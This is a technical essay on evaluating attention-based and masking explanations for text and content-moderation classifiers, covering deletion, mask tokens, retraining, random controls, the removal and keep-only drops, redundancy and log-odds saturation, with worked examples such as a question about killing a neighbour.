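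Transformer layers mix information between positions, so an encoder may give "neighbour" a large last-layer weight only because the hidden state at that position contains information about "kill". If the test therefore masks "neighbour", "kill" remains in the text, and the encoder can pass information about it through another position.

Pruthi and colleagues found the second mechanism in the model without an encoder. That model learned much longer vectors for the penalised words during training, so a tiny attention weight multiplied by a long vector still had a large effect. By contrast, the large weights on BERT's separator tokens have little effect because those tokens have short vectors.

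With long inputs, a head can also produce exactly the same output from different attention weights. In the smaller version of BERT, each value vector has 64 components, so keeping a head's output fixed imposes at most 64 conditions on the weights, and keeping their total at one adds another. A text with more than 65 tokens has more weights than conditions, so some change to the weights must leave the output as it was. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough change of this kind keeps them positive. *Order in the Court* credits Brunner and colleagues (2020) with a correction that removes the part of the weights with no effect on the output. A short comment may stay within the limit, but a guard model's input includes its policy as well as the message and will usually exceed it.

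Finally, each position keeps some of its information from layer to layer, so the read-out position can pick up information about "kill" in an early layer and carry it to the end without attending to the word again. Other heads may also supply this information, so the classifier may not need the head with the most striking attention pattern.

### Interventions on attention in 2025 and 2026

Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested such a case directly in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*. Earlier work had identified four heads in the small version of GPT-2, a decoder, that attend from verbs to their subjects. After "The woman by the window is", "amused" fits the woman and "dusty" fits the window. Timkey and Linzen restricted the four heads so that, at the verb, they could attend only to "window". If the heads determine what the model treats as the subject, it should then prefer "dusty".

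They measured the preference as

$$\sigma = \frac{P - P_{\text{window}}}{P_{\text{woman}} - P_{\text{window}}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of "amused" when the choice is between the two words. $P_{\text{woman}}$ and $P_{\text{window}}$ are this probability after "The woman is" and "The window is", respectively. A value of 1 means the model treats the woman as the subject, and 0 means it treats the window as the subject.

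The average was 0.94 before the intervention and 0.72 after it. A model that had switched to the wrong noun would have scored below 0.5. Timkey and Linzen also compared the four subject heads with 500 random sets of four other heads, resampling heads and sentences 100,000 times. On the measure based on word pairs, the random heads had the larger effect in 12.3 per cent of resamples, too many to conclude that the subject heads are special. On a second measure, covering every possible next word, they did so in 3.5 per cent, just within the 5 per cent limit Timkey and Linzen used.

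Even forcing these heads to attend only to the wrong word only partly shifted the model's predictions. The other 140 heads could still supply information about the subject. The experiment is recent, but it tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on 48 sentences of one type.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, included somewhat newer decoders with up to three billion parameters. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax, in every layer and head. This raised attention to these tokens by 16 to 24 per cent but had no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or the smaller Llama 3.2 model. It seemed to harm the larger Llama model, and in OPT-1.3B the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

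The tokens did matter in some models. In OPT, replacing prepositions hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Dangal and Shakya infer that these tokens contribute more through what their hidden states contain than through how much attention they receive. The evidence is weak in places. They confirmed the increase in attention only at short range, while the null results concern longer distances, and each Llama experiment used only two random seeds.

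*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of inserted text across 36 matched cases. Only one kind changed the model's behaviour, and it was not the kind that drew the most attention. More surprising wording drew more attention. If moderation classifiers behave similarly, slurs and strange spellings could receive high attention whether or not the verdict depends on them, but 36 cases are too few to support a strong conclusion.

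In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) accept that averaging attention weights over heads is unreliable, so they treat each head as a separate source of evidence. They remove parts of the input, record how the model's output changes, and use the results to learn how much each head's attention should count. The resulting scores perform about as well as methods that need many removals for each text, with much less computation.

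*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reads images. For a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer, its method uses 1,152 attention values per image region to predict the effect of blocking that region. The method learns from cases the model answered correctly. A version for moderation should also learn from wrong verdicts, because the masking test is most needed to explain false alarms like the one on "How do I kill a running process without rebooting?"

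Attention weights in a transformer therefore do contain information about which words it uses, but extracting that information requires calibrating the weights against the effect of actually removing words. A plain average over heads lacks this calibration. None of these experiments used a moderation classifier, so how well the plain average identifies the words a particular guard model uses still has to be measured.

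### Checking the candidates

Attention can suggest which words to mask, but masking them is needed to confirm that they affected the classifier's decision. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) applies this approach to legal cases, using attention to select sentences and then checking how the predictions change without them.

Tokpo and Calders (2022), in *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling*, had to find the words that made a BERT classifier call a text biased. They rejected attention as "not very effective", citing Jain and Wallace, and used LIME, which estimates each word's influence by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for similar texts. But Jain and Wallace's evidence came mainly from BiLSTMs, and Narasimhan's comparison of masking methods, also on an LSTM, had favoured attention over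 gradients. The better method for ranking words may differ between classifiers.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes the perturbation curve, the standard way to compare rankings on a given model. One removes the top $k$ units in a ranking, measures the fall in the log probability of the original output, and plots the fall against $k$. The better ranking has the larger area under its curve. For a moderation classifier, one would draw separate curves for attention, gradients and random order. If attention does no better than random order, its ranking is useless for finding the words that classifier uses, even if the top words look sensible.

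Skipping this check is most dangerous when masking the attended words does not change the verdict. Suppose a classifier gives the question about killing a neighbour a harm score of 0.95, and "neighbour" and "caught" receive the most attention. Masking both lowers the score only to 0.93, but masking "kill" alone lowers it to 0.20. The verdict therefore depended on a topic word that was not among the two most attended words. Someone who ran only the first test could wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the meaning of the whole question rather than a few conspicuous words.

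If masking the listed words lowers the score much more than masking random words does, that is evidence that the classifier uses the listed words, whether they were chosen by attention, gradients or a guess. An unchanged score is evidence only about the masked words.

For short texts, the remedy is to mask every possible set of words. Serrano and Smith could not do this because their texts were too long. The question about the neighbour has nine words, so there are only 511 ways to mask one or more of them, and a small classifier can score them all quickly. A message of 100 words allows 100 single removals and 4,950 pairs, but larger sets soon become too numerous to test. For longer messages, the test has to use several lists of words, including one from leave-one-out and a hand-made list of topic words, before anyone treats an unchanged verdict as a sign that the classifier does not rely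 on topic.

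## Ways of removing words and the errors each introduces

Whichever list supplies the words, the test still has to make them unavailable to the classifier. There are five common ways to do this, and each gives the classifier something different to read. (Shuffling the words is a separate kind of test, since it keeps the vocabulary and destroys the order.) Here is what happens to "kill" in question B:

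| Operation | What the classifier reads | Length and positions | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "How do I my neighbour without getting caught?" | One word shorter; later words move forward | Broken |
| Mask token | "How do I ▢ my neighbour without getting caught?" | Unchanged | Intact around a marked gap |
| Neutral word | "How do I visit my neighbour without getting caught?" | Unchanged if both words have equally many tokens | Intact |
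| Word from a language model | "How do I avoid my neighbour without getting caught?" | As above | Intact |
| Blocked attention | The original text, with the position of "kill" hidden from all others | Unchanged | An unmarked gap |

### Deletion and mask tokens

Deletion works on any classifier because it requires only submitting a text and reading the score. The classifier gets no sign that a word is missing. Deletion sometimes adds meaning, as when removing "never" turns "I would never hurt her" into a threat. It also shortens the text, and length can help predict a label. For this reason, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) used mask tokens instead in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*.

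A mask token is a placeholder for a removed word. BERT learns during training to predict masked words from the words around them, so its hidden state at the masked position may contain a prediction such as "kill" or "rob". If the rest of the question implies a crime, the harm score can then stay high even though the word is masked.

BERT-style models are usually pretrained with 12 to 15 per cent of tokens hidden. Masking one of the nine words in question B hides 11 per cent, so the result should resemble the pretraining inputs. But fine-tuning BERT as a moderation classifier normally uses complete texts, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, warn that the model is then likely to lose what it learned about the mask token. BERT's "unknown" token is an even worse replacement because it stands for characters missing from the vocabulary and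 so rarely appears in training.

Many guard models are decoders, which learn by predicting the next token and have no trained mask token, so they process a typed "[MASK]" as ordinary text. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested alternatives on GPT-2. They kept the fifth of the tokens with the highest attention, removed the rest, and counted how often this preserved more of the original score than keeping a random fifth. It did so in 59.8 per cent of comparisons when the removed tokens were deleted, but in only about 13 per cent when they were replaced with unknown or padding tokens. They attribute the low figure to degenerate outputs and advise against using either token with decoders.

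For models that follow instructions, Madsen and colleagues (2023) suggest a prompt explaining that a placeholder marks redacted content. Adding this explanation to a guard model's prompt changes the template the model was trained on. The placeholder could also keep the score high, because a question about doing something redacted to a neighbour without getting caught looks worse than one with an innocent verb.

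### Neutral words and words from a language model

Replacing a word with a neutral one of the same part of speech keeps the sentence grammatical, but the new word adds its own meaning. Changing "kill" to "visit" in "How do I kill my neighbour without getting caught?" suggests trespass or an affair, while changing it to "thank" suggests a surprise. The fall in the score measures the difference between "kill" and its replacement, so a test should use several replacements and report how much the results vary.

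A language model can propose words that fit the context, which removes the tester's own choice. One can also average over its proposals, weighting each by its probability:

$$\bar p = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{context})\; p(\text{harmful} \mid \text{text with } w)$$

Suppose the language model assigns probability 0.2 to "kill", 0.3 to "rob" and 0.5 to "avoid", and the classifier gives the resulting questions harm scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. The weighted average is 0.61, but it includes "kill", the word the test was supposed to remove. Leaving out "kill" and rescaling the other two probabilities gives about 0.53.

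If the neutral word "visit" scores 0.15, substituting it for "kill" lowers the score by 0.80, whereas substituting the language model's proposals lowers it by 0.42. The smaller figure is the effect of "kill" beyond what the context already implies, so it better measures how much that exact word contributed to the score. Balkir and co-authors use this kind of infilling in their measures for hate-speech classifiers. The larger figure is more useful for testing whether the classifier would flag an otherwise identical question about something harmless.

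### Blocking attention

The last operation leaves the text unchanged. The tester sets the attention scores for "kill" to minus infinity before the softmax, so every other position gives it zero attention weight. The position numbers don't change, and the remaining tokens share the attention that "kill" would have received. This requires access to the model's internals.

It also has to happen in every layer. By the late layers, earlier ones have already copied information about "kill" to other positions. The two-layer example used above for attention rollout shows how much can survive. There, "kill" accounted for 0.35 of the read-out position. Blocking it only in layer 2 changes the classification token's weights in that layer from (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) to (0.25, 0, 0.75). Adding the identity matrix and halving gives (0.625, 0, 0.375), so the share of "kill" is now

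$$0.625 \times 0.3 + 0.375 \times 0.3 = 0.30$$

The block has removed only a seventh of it. Blocking "kill" in both layers brings the share to zero.

If attention to a word is blocked only in the early layers, later layers can still read the word, because its position keeps its own state from layer to layer. In a guard such as HaloGuard 2.0, blocking only the ordinary attention layers would also leave information about the word in the running state of the linear-attention layers.

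Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From BERT to LLMs*, hid words from BERT to find out which ones it needs to choose a Chinese measure word (a word like "sheet" in "a sheet of paper"). BERT chose correctly 62.3 per cent of the time with the whole sentence available, 58.4 per cent with all the words before the gap hidden, and 60.9 per cent with the words after the noun hidden. With just the noun hidden, accuracy fell to 33.2 per cent. General disruption from hiding words can't easily explain that pattern, since hiding a single noun reduced accuracy far more than hiding several other words.

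### The unfamiliar-input objection

Most of these operations produce inputs unlike the classifier's training data, so the score may fall for that reason even if the classifier did not rely much on the removed word.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much unfamiliar input can reduce accuracy in image classification. A model classified 76.68 per cent of the test photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent after a random 90 per cent of each image's pixels were replaced with a constant colour. A new model trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for fairly good classification, and most of the first model's loss of accuracy came from the unfamiliar input. Masking one word in a sentence is much milder than removing nine tenths of an image,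 but masking half of a short comment could cause the same problem.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection should be stated more carefully. If replacing a word lowers a trained model's score, the replacement caused the fall, but it matters where the new score comes from. They imagine a BERT model that learns to classify single words and is tested by replacing each word with the mask token. The removal drop (the fall in the original label's score after masking, called comprehensiveness in the literature) is then the word's score minus the mask token's score. No training example taught the model what score to give the mask token, so that score depends largely on things like the random weights from which training started. Two copies of a moderation classifier trained from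 different starting weights could agree on every real text and still give the mask token harm scores of 0.9 and 0.2.

Deleting words may also bias a guard model's score upward. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, warns that unnatural text can cause unwarranted behaviour in a language model, including refusal. People who try to get past guards often garble their wording, so a guard may have learned to treat broken text as suspicious. Its score would then stay high after "kill" was deleted, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the guard had understood the rest of the question.

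The strangeness of masked text also makes it harder to compare classifiers. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that repeated masking pushes a model's internal representations away from those of normal text, and argues against using masking scores to rank models. If masking lowers one classifier's score by 0.6 and another's by 0.3, the first may rely more on topic words, or it may just be more sensitive to missing words.

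Hase and colleagues removed the same random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of tokens in five ways and compared the accuracy of ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models, which are closely related. Blocking attention and using mask tokens preserved accuracy best. On short film reviews, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa, and replacing the input vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT. Averaging over a language model's proposals was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although its texts should have looked the most natural. Perhaps the language model filled the gaps with words that pointed to a different label, in which case the lower accuracy reflects misleading content more than unnatural text.

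### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). For a moderation classifier, a researcher would rank the words in every training and test text, mask the top 10 per cent, train a new classifier on the masked texts, and measure its accuracy. The researcher would then repeat this with larger shares and compare the results with those from random masking. Because the new classifier was trained on masked texts, a greater loss of accuracy than under random masking suggests that the top-ranked words carried information about the label.

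If accuracy doesn't fall after masking, the masked words may have been uninformative, or other words may carry the same information. The 2021 paper by Madsen and colleagues gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." After "great" is masked, a new model can still learn from "liked". Their method, Recursive ROAR, ranks the words again after each round of masking, so a good ranking should pick "liked" next. On hospital records for diabetes, which are long and repetitive, masking words by gradient ranking beat random masking only when the words were re-ranked this way. Across eight datasets, no ranking method was consistently best.

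The main drawback of ROAR is that it tests a retrained classifier instead of the deployed one. With "kill" masked throughout the training data, the new classifier may stay accurate by learning to rely on "without getting caught", a phrase the deployed classifier may never have used. ROAR therefore shows which information the dataset contains, but an operator wants to know which information the deployed classifier uses. ROAR also evaluates rankings over a whole dataset and cannot show why a classifier flagged a particular question.

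The positions of the masks can also leak the label. If the original classifier's top-ranked words are usually verbs in harmful texts and nouns in harmless ones, the new classifier can learn the label from where the gaps are. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness in experiments with images. When they processed importance maps in ways that could not add information about the model, such as blurring, the maps' ROAR scores often improved. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified image datasets and trained five models on each.

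### Training the classifier on masked texts

Training a classifier to handle masked text in advance avoids training a new one for every test. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of each text to the training data, with the same label and 50 to 95 per cent of its tokens removed at random. Test accuracy on unmasked texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal operations almost disappeared.

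Removing words also caused smaller drops after the extra training. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a random search for the most important words found an average drop of 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 in models with the extra training. Hase and colleagues attribute the larger drops to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme. That is plausible, but the training may also have taught the models to rely on more words, so losing a few mattered less. The two explanations are hard to separate because the comparison is between different models.

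The 2023 method from Madsen and colleagues varies the amount of masking more widely. It leaves half of each training batch complete and masks each text in the other half at a rate drawn from between 0 and 100 per cent. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets, though training took up to roughly twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on two artificial tasks. When every word was masked, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common label, which shows how badly they handled the masks. Madsen and colleagues also compared the hidden states for masked test texts with those for masked validation texts. Only models trained with the new method consistently passed this check, though passing it cannot prove that an input is familiar to the model.

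On short film reviews, they measured how much faster accuracy fell when they masked words in order of leave-one-out score than in random order. The area between the two curves was 51.6 per cent when the ranking separated words that support the predicted label from words that oppose it, and 16.6 per cent when it didn't. Attention weights don't have a sign, so ranking words by attention can't separate them this way. If a list contains both "kill", which raises the harm score, and "process", which lowers it, masking them together can hide the effect of each.

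Training with masks ensures that the tested model is the one in use only if the operator deploys the mask-trained model. An operator that already has a classifier in use would have to replace it. The method also requires a mask token, and Madsen and colleagues leave its extension to decoders for future work.

### Fluent replacements and tests on large language models

A third reply is to keep the classifier and make the altered texts more natural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, propose this for decoders, generating a fluent alternative text to use in place of one with gaps. This tests the deployed model but introduces new content. *From Plausible to Actionable* cautions that such synthetic texts can have exploitable artefacts of their own.

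Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice of removal method matters in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Besides deleting words, they tried replacing them with tokens from other texts in the same dataset, excluding tokens that indicated a label. The resulting texts are usually not fluent ("gorgeous a seductive an"), but they keep their original length. The figures below are win rates for the attended tokens against random sets of equal size, where 50 per cent is chance.

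| Model and task | Deletion | Filling the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention looks informative with deletion but worse than chance with filling. On long reviews, filling gives the better result. Changing the operation moved five of the 28 model and task combinations across the 55 per cent line that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence. They recommend reporting results from at least two operations and treating disagreement as uncertainty. These experiments removed four fifths of each text, and none used a moderation classifier, so masking one or two words in a guard's input may produce smaller differences. Using two operations still takes little extra work. For an encoder, mask tokens and blocked attention make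 a reasonable pair. For a guard model available only through an interface, the remaining options are deleting words and trying several neutral replacements.

### Controls

Comparing the results with those from removing random words also helps to answer the objection that the classifier's output may change because the input is unfamiliar. The comparison must remove the same number of random words as attended words, using the same method, and preferably the same number of tokens.

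A large drop after removing chosen words means little unless removing random words causes a smaller one. Basu and Chakraborty ran 120 tests on larger models, removing steps of written reasoning instead of words. They compared the raw drop with the win rate, which is the share of random removals that did less damage than removing the chosen steps. The two measures disagreed in 44 per cent of the tests, nearly always because the raw drop looked convincing but removing random steps did about as much damage. In one sentiment test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the raw drop was 0.86, but the win rate was only 20 per cent.

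With $M$ random sets, a suitable p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets with at least as large a drop}}{M + 1}$$

With 50 sets, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/51, or about 0.02. But Question B has nine words, so a test that masks one of them has only eight alternatives. Even if masking "kill" has a larger effect than masking any other word, $p$ is 1/9, or about 0.11. A convincing result for short messages therefore requires testing many of these messages.

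Random words are also a weak control. Many will be words like "my" and "do", which carry little information, and removing them may disturb the sentence less than removing its main verb. A stricter control uses words with the same part of speech and similar frequency to the attended words. Frequency matters because rare words tend to be more informative and may leave a more noticeable gap. Basu and Chakraborty's random sets match only the number of tokens, so they don't rule out that attended words have a larger effect just because they are content words. In question B, none of the other verbs is a good match for "kill", because "do" and "getting" are much more common and "caught" bears on intent. Matches will often have to come from other harmful texts, and the comparison will then be between average drops.

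Masking the lowest-ranked words tests whether attention ranks words by their effect on the score. If masking them lowers the score as much as masking the top-ranked words, it does not. Hooker and colleagues also tested a ranking that ignored the model, using a filter that finds edges in images. For text, a similar baseline could rank words by rarity. If masking the rarest words lowers the score as much as masking the most attended ones, attention is no better than rarity at identifying the words that affect the score.

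Masking words in harmless texts can show whether the mask itself looks harmful to the classifier. None of the comparisons above can show this, because the same mask appears on both sides. If "How do I reset my router without losing my settings?" has a harm score of 0.05, and masking "reset" raises it to 0.40, the mask has made a harmless question look more harmful. The same effect could explain a score that stays high after "kill" is masked in question B.

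## What a changed or unchanged verdict shows

Masking "kill" in question B ("How do I kill my neighbour without getting caught?") might lower the harm score from 0.95 to 0.20 even if the classifier understood the question perfectly. Such a drop therefore doesn't show that the classifier relied on the question's topic.

### Removal drop and keep-only drop

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, use two measures. Let $y$ be the label that the classifier gave to the full text $x$, and let $p_y$ be its score for that label. If $r$ stands for the chosen words and $x \setminus r$ for the text without them, then

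$$\text{removal drop} = p_y(x) - p_y(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{keep-only drop} = p_y(x) - p_y(r)$$

ERASER calls the removal drop comprehensiveness and the keep-only drop sufficiency. A large removal drop means that the score depended on the chosen words. A small keep-only drop means that those words alone produce nearly the whole score. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) defines sufficiency as 1 minus the keep-only drop, so a high value in that paper corresponds to a low one in ERASER.

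Either drop can be negative. If a classifier wrongly gives question A ("How do I kill a running process without rebooting?") a harm score of 0.90, and masking "process" raises it to 0.94, the removal drop is −0.04, which means "process" was slightly lowering the score.

Both drops also depend on how many words the tester chooses. DeYoung and colleagues average them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in a ranking, and do the same for random rankings. Their classifiers for shorter texts put an LSTM and a single attention layer on top of BERT. On film reviews, the average removal drop was 0.129 for attended words and 0.058 for random ones. On FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, it was 0.037 and 0.034, so masking attended words lowered the score hardly more than masking random ones. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only the attended words lowered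 the score more (0.583) than keeping only random words (0.487). DeYoung and colleagues do not claim that these are the best measures, and they describe how to measure faithfulness as an open problem.

### The inference from a changed verdict to topic

The masking test takes a changed verdict as evidence that the classifier relies on topic. That inference has four premises:

1. The attention ranking found words that the classifier uses.
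2. Masking removed those words and changed nothing else that affects the score.
3. The words carry the topic of the text but not the writer's intent.
4. A classifier that tracked intent would have kept its verdict without them.

The dispute over attention concerns the first premise, and random controls help check the second. A tester who is satisfied that both hold can still draw the wrong conclusion, because the other two often fail in content moderation.

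In question B, "kill" indicates that the text is about violence and also names what the writer wants to do. In "Why do people kill?" it only indicates the topic. Whether a word carries intent therefore depends on the sentence, so a fixed list of topic words cannot settle it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), a paper on misleading correlations in language data, observes more generally that context, such as negation, can change the meaning of any part of a text.

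Names of groups cause the same difficulty in hate speech detection. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) compares "I hate women" with "I hate oranges". A classifier shouldn't flag a sentence just because it mentions women, but it needs the word "women" to recognise the first sentence as hate speech, since the second isn't. So if masking "women" changes the verdict, the classifier may still be working correctly.

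One remedy is to have people label each word as topic, intent, both or neither before anyone runs the test and without seeing the attention ranking. Otherwise the tester may call a word "topic" because masking it changed the verdict. A single annotator won't be enough. In *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021) asked crowd workers to say whether each of 500 texts was polite, offensive, angry and so on, and to highlight the words that made them think so. Three workers judged each combination of text and style. On average, they agreed on the label of the whole text 73.2 per cent of the time, but their agreement on which words to highlight was only 27.7 per cent.

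The same study shows why human labels are useful. Hayati and colleagues compared the words people highlighted with those that mattered most to BERT, using integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one). BERT often relied on topical words that people had passed over, such as "movies" and "baseball", which counted as signs of joy. Sorting words by their importance to the model would have grouped these with the evidence for joy instead of with the topic, where the human labels place them.

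### When the masked text no longer supports its label

The fourth premise assumes that the right verdict stays the same when the topic words are masked. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, show that this holds for some misleading words but not others. A positive film review is still positive with the director's name masked, so a classifier that changes its verdict has made a mistake. Their other example pairs "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" with "The differential will not grow", which contradicts it. With "not" masked, nobody can tell whether the second sentence contradicts the first, so even an ideal reader would have to withdraw the original answer.

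Negation words are well-known shortcuts on this task because people who write contradictions for training data tend to use them. Joshi and colleagues argue that a model should still depend on "not". The model errs when it bases its answer on "not" and ignores the words around it. Similarly, a classifier should use the word "kill" but should not flag every text that contains it.

The tester therefore needs to know which verdict the masked text still supports, and the most direct way to find out is to ask people. Joshi and colleagues likewise suggest altering texts with a language model and then collecting new labels for them. For question B, readers who have not seen the original would judge "How do I … my neighbour without getting caught?" as harmful, acceptable or impossible to tell. If 17 of 20 readers still call it harmful, a classifier whose score falls to 0.20 has missed evidence that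 the readers used. If most readers can't tell, the score should fall considerably, and a score that stays at 0.95 is a cause for concern.

Such judgements will be noisy. Ferrao and colleagues found only moderate agreement on complete prompts that were deliberately difficult, and masking a verb will not improve agreement. A harm score of 0.60 also does not mean that 60 per cent of readers would call the text harmful, so the comparison works better for verdicts than for exact scores.

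### Three classifiers that agree on question B

The following scores are invented. All three classifiers flag question B with the same confidence, and the threshold is 0.50.

| | Question B | B with "kill" masked | "Kill" alone | Question A (harmless) | Removal drop | Keep-only drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
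| Classifier 3 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The removal drop alone doesn't show that Classifier 1 depends more on topic than Classifier 3, because both lose 0.75 and change their verdict when "kill" is removed. The word by itself is enough for Classifier 1, which scores it 0.88 with no sentence around it and flags the programmer's question despite "running process" and "rebooting". Classifier 3 scores the bare word 0.15 and passes the programmer's question. It needs "kill" together with something else, perhaps "neighbour", to flag question B.

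Classifier 2 keeps its verdict without "kill", so the removal drop suggests that it, unlike Classifier 1, relies on intent. That may be right, but Classifier 2 might instead flag any text that contains "without getting caught", and none of the scores in the table would show this. A useful check would be a harmless text with the same phrase, such as "How do I plan my neighbour's surprise party without getting caught?" If Classifier 2 flags that as well, it relies on a different shortcut from Classifier 1.

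Balkır and colleagues found the contrast between Classifiers 1 and 3 in a real classifier, but between two words rather than two classifiers. They tested a BERT classifier trained on tweets labelled for hate speech, using many altered versions of hateful template sentences. They chose to test the names of groups, without using attention. A word's necessity is roughly how often the verdict changes when a language model replaces the word, and its sufficiency is how often the verdict stays the same when the language model replaces other words and leaves that one in place. "Women" and "Muslims" had similar necessity, 0.82 and 0.89, but their sufficiency was 0.29 and 0.81, a difference that necessity alone would not show. The classifier also flagged 2 per cent of neutral and positive sentences about women and 78 per cent of those about Muslims.

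### What the extra scores depend on

A classifier's score for a single word is hard to interpret without its score for an empty text. Carton and colleagues give the example of a harmless Wikipedia comment, roughly "makes sense, have a good one". Their classifier labelled an empty text as free of personal attacks, so removing every word from the comment barely changed its score. Conversely, if Classifier 1 gave an empty text a harm score of 0.85, we would learn very little about the word "kill" from its score of 0.88.

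They therefore divide the removal drop by the difference between the full text's score and an empty text's score. Suppose the empty text scores 0.05 with Classifier 1 and 0.20 with Classifier 3. The removal drop of 0.75 is then 83 per cent of the difference for Classifier 1 (0.75 out of 0.90) and all of it for Classifier 3 (0.75 out of 0.75). Equal drops can thus reflect different degrees of dependence. Carton and colleagues also found that both measures could keep fluctuating during training after accuracy had settled, so two saved versions of one classifier may give noticeably different results.

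*Normalized AOPC* (2024) describes a related problem with averaging removal drops over a ranking. The highest and lowest possible averages differ between models, even models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. An average of 0.25 could be close to the maximum for one model and mediocre for another. Comparing averages across models therefore requires a correction, though comparing rankings within one model does not.

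Matched pairs avoid strange inputs such as a lone word, but questions A and B differ in more than intent. Question A contains "process" and "rebooting", and a classifier might pass it only because technical words are rare in harmful training texts. It could then still flag "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" Joshi and colleagues measured how much the choice of test texts can matter. They used two sets of sentence pairs in which the two sentences share most of their words but one does not follow from the other. Both sets are meant to catch models that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence follows from another, yet RoBERTa-large was right on 93.6 per cent of one set and 56.2 per cent of the other. The harder set required the model to handle constructions that were rare in its training data, such as sentences with "probably", so some of its errors may have had nothing to do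 with shared words. To test "kill", a tester needs several harmless contexts, including ordinary ones without technical vocabulary.

### Redundant words

An unchanged verdict is easy to misread because the remaining text may repeat what the tester masked. Carton and colleagues discuss a Wikipedia comment that contained two personal attacks, only one of which annotators had highlighted. Keeping just the highlighted words preserved the classifier's score, and removing them lowered it by only 0.001. The small drop suggested that the highlighted attack didn't matter to the classifier, but that attack alone was enough for a confident verdict. The score barely fell because the other attack was still there and had the same effect.

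Carton and colleagues devised a way to detect this. They start with the words that people highlighted, drop a random 5 per cent of them from the chosen set, then 10 per cent, and so on, and recompute both measures each time. When the chosen words repeat one another, a few of them are enough to produce the verdict, so the score for the chosen words alone falls slowly. The removal drop shrinks quickly because the dropped words go back into the rest of the text, where one of them is enough to restore the verdict. When the words only work in combination, the score for the chosen words alone falls quickly and the removal drop shrinks slowly, because an incomplete combination is useless in either place.

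The highlighted words were largely redundant in both the personal-attack comments and the film reviews. If abusive messages generally contain this much redundancy, masking one word at a time will often not change the verdict of a classifier that relies heavily on vocabulary.

The tester can fix this by masking words in groups. If a message contains "kill", "murder" and "stab", the tester masks all three together. If human labels are available, they can mask all the topic words, then all the intent words, then both groups, and compare the three results.

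### Saturated scores

A classifier's score can also stay high because it was extremely confident to begin with. The softmax squeezes large differences into a narrow range near 1, and one can undo this by converting the score to log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is ten times as large in probability as a fall from 0.9999 to 0.99, but less than a tenth as large in log-odds (0.4 versus 4.6).

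A hypothetical classifier's log-odds start at −2 and rise by 4 for each violent verb. A message with "kill" and "murder" has log-odds of 6, a score of 0.998. Masking "kill" lowers the log-odds to 2 and the score to 0.88, still well above the threshold. Masking "murder" too lowers them to −2 and 0.12. The first mask lowers the score by 0.12 and the second by 0.76, which makes the second verb look far more important, even though each mask lowers the log-odds by 4.

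Log-odds will not reveal true redundancy if the tester masks only one word. If a text has two violent verbs and the classifier only detects whether there is at least one, masking one of them, such as "kill", leaves the log-odds unchanged. The tester has to mask both verbs to see any effect.

For a guard model that rescales its "safe" and "unsafe" probabilities to sum to one, the log-odds are the difference between the two tokens' scores before the softmax. A tester who gets only a verdict or a rounded score through an interface cannot compute the log-odds. It makes sense to report probabilities alongside log-odds, because a fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 lowers the log-odds by 2.3, but the classifier blocks the message either way.

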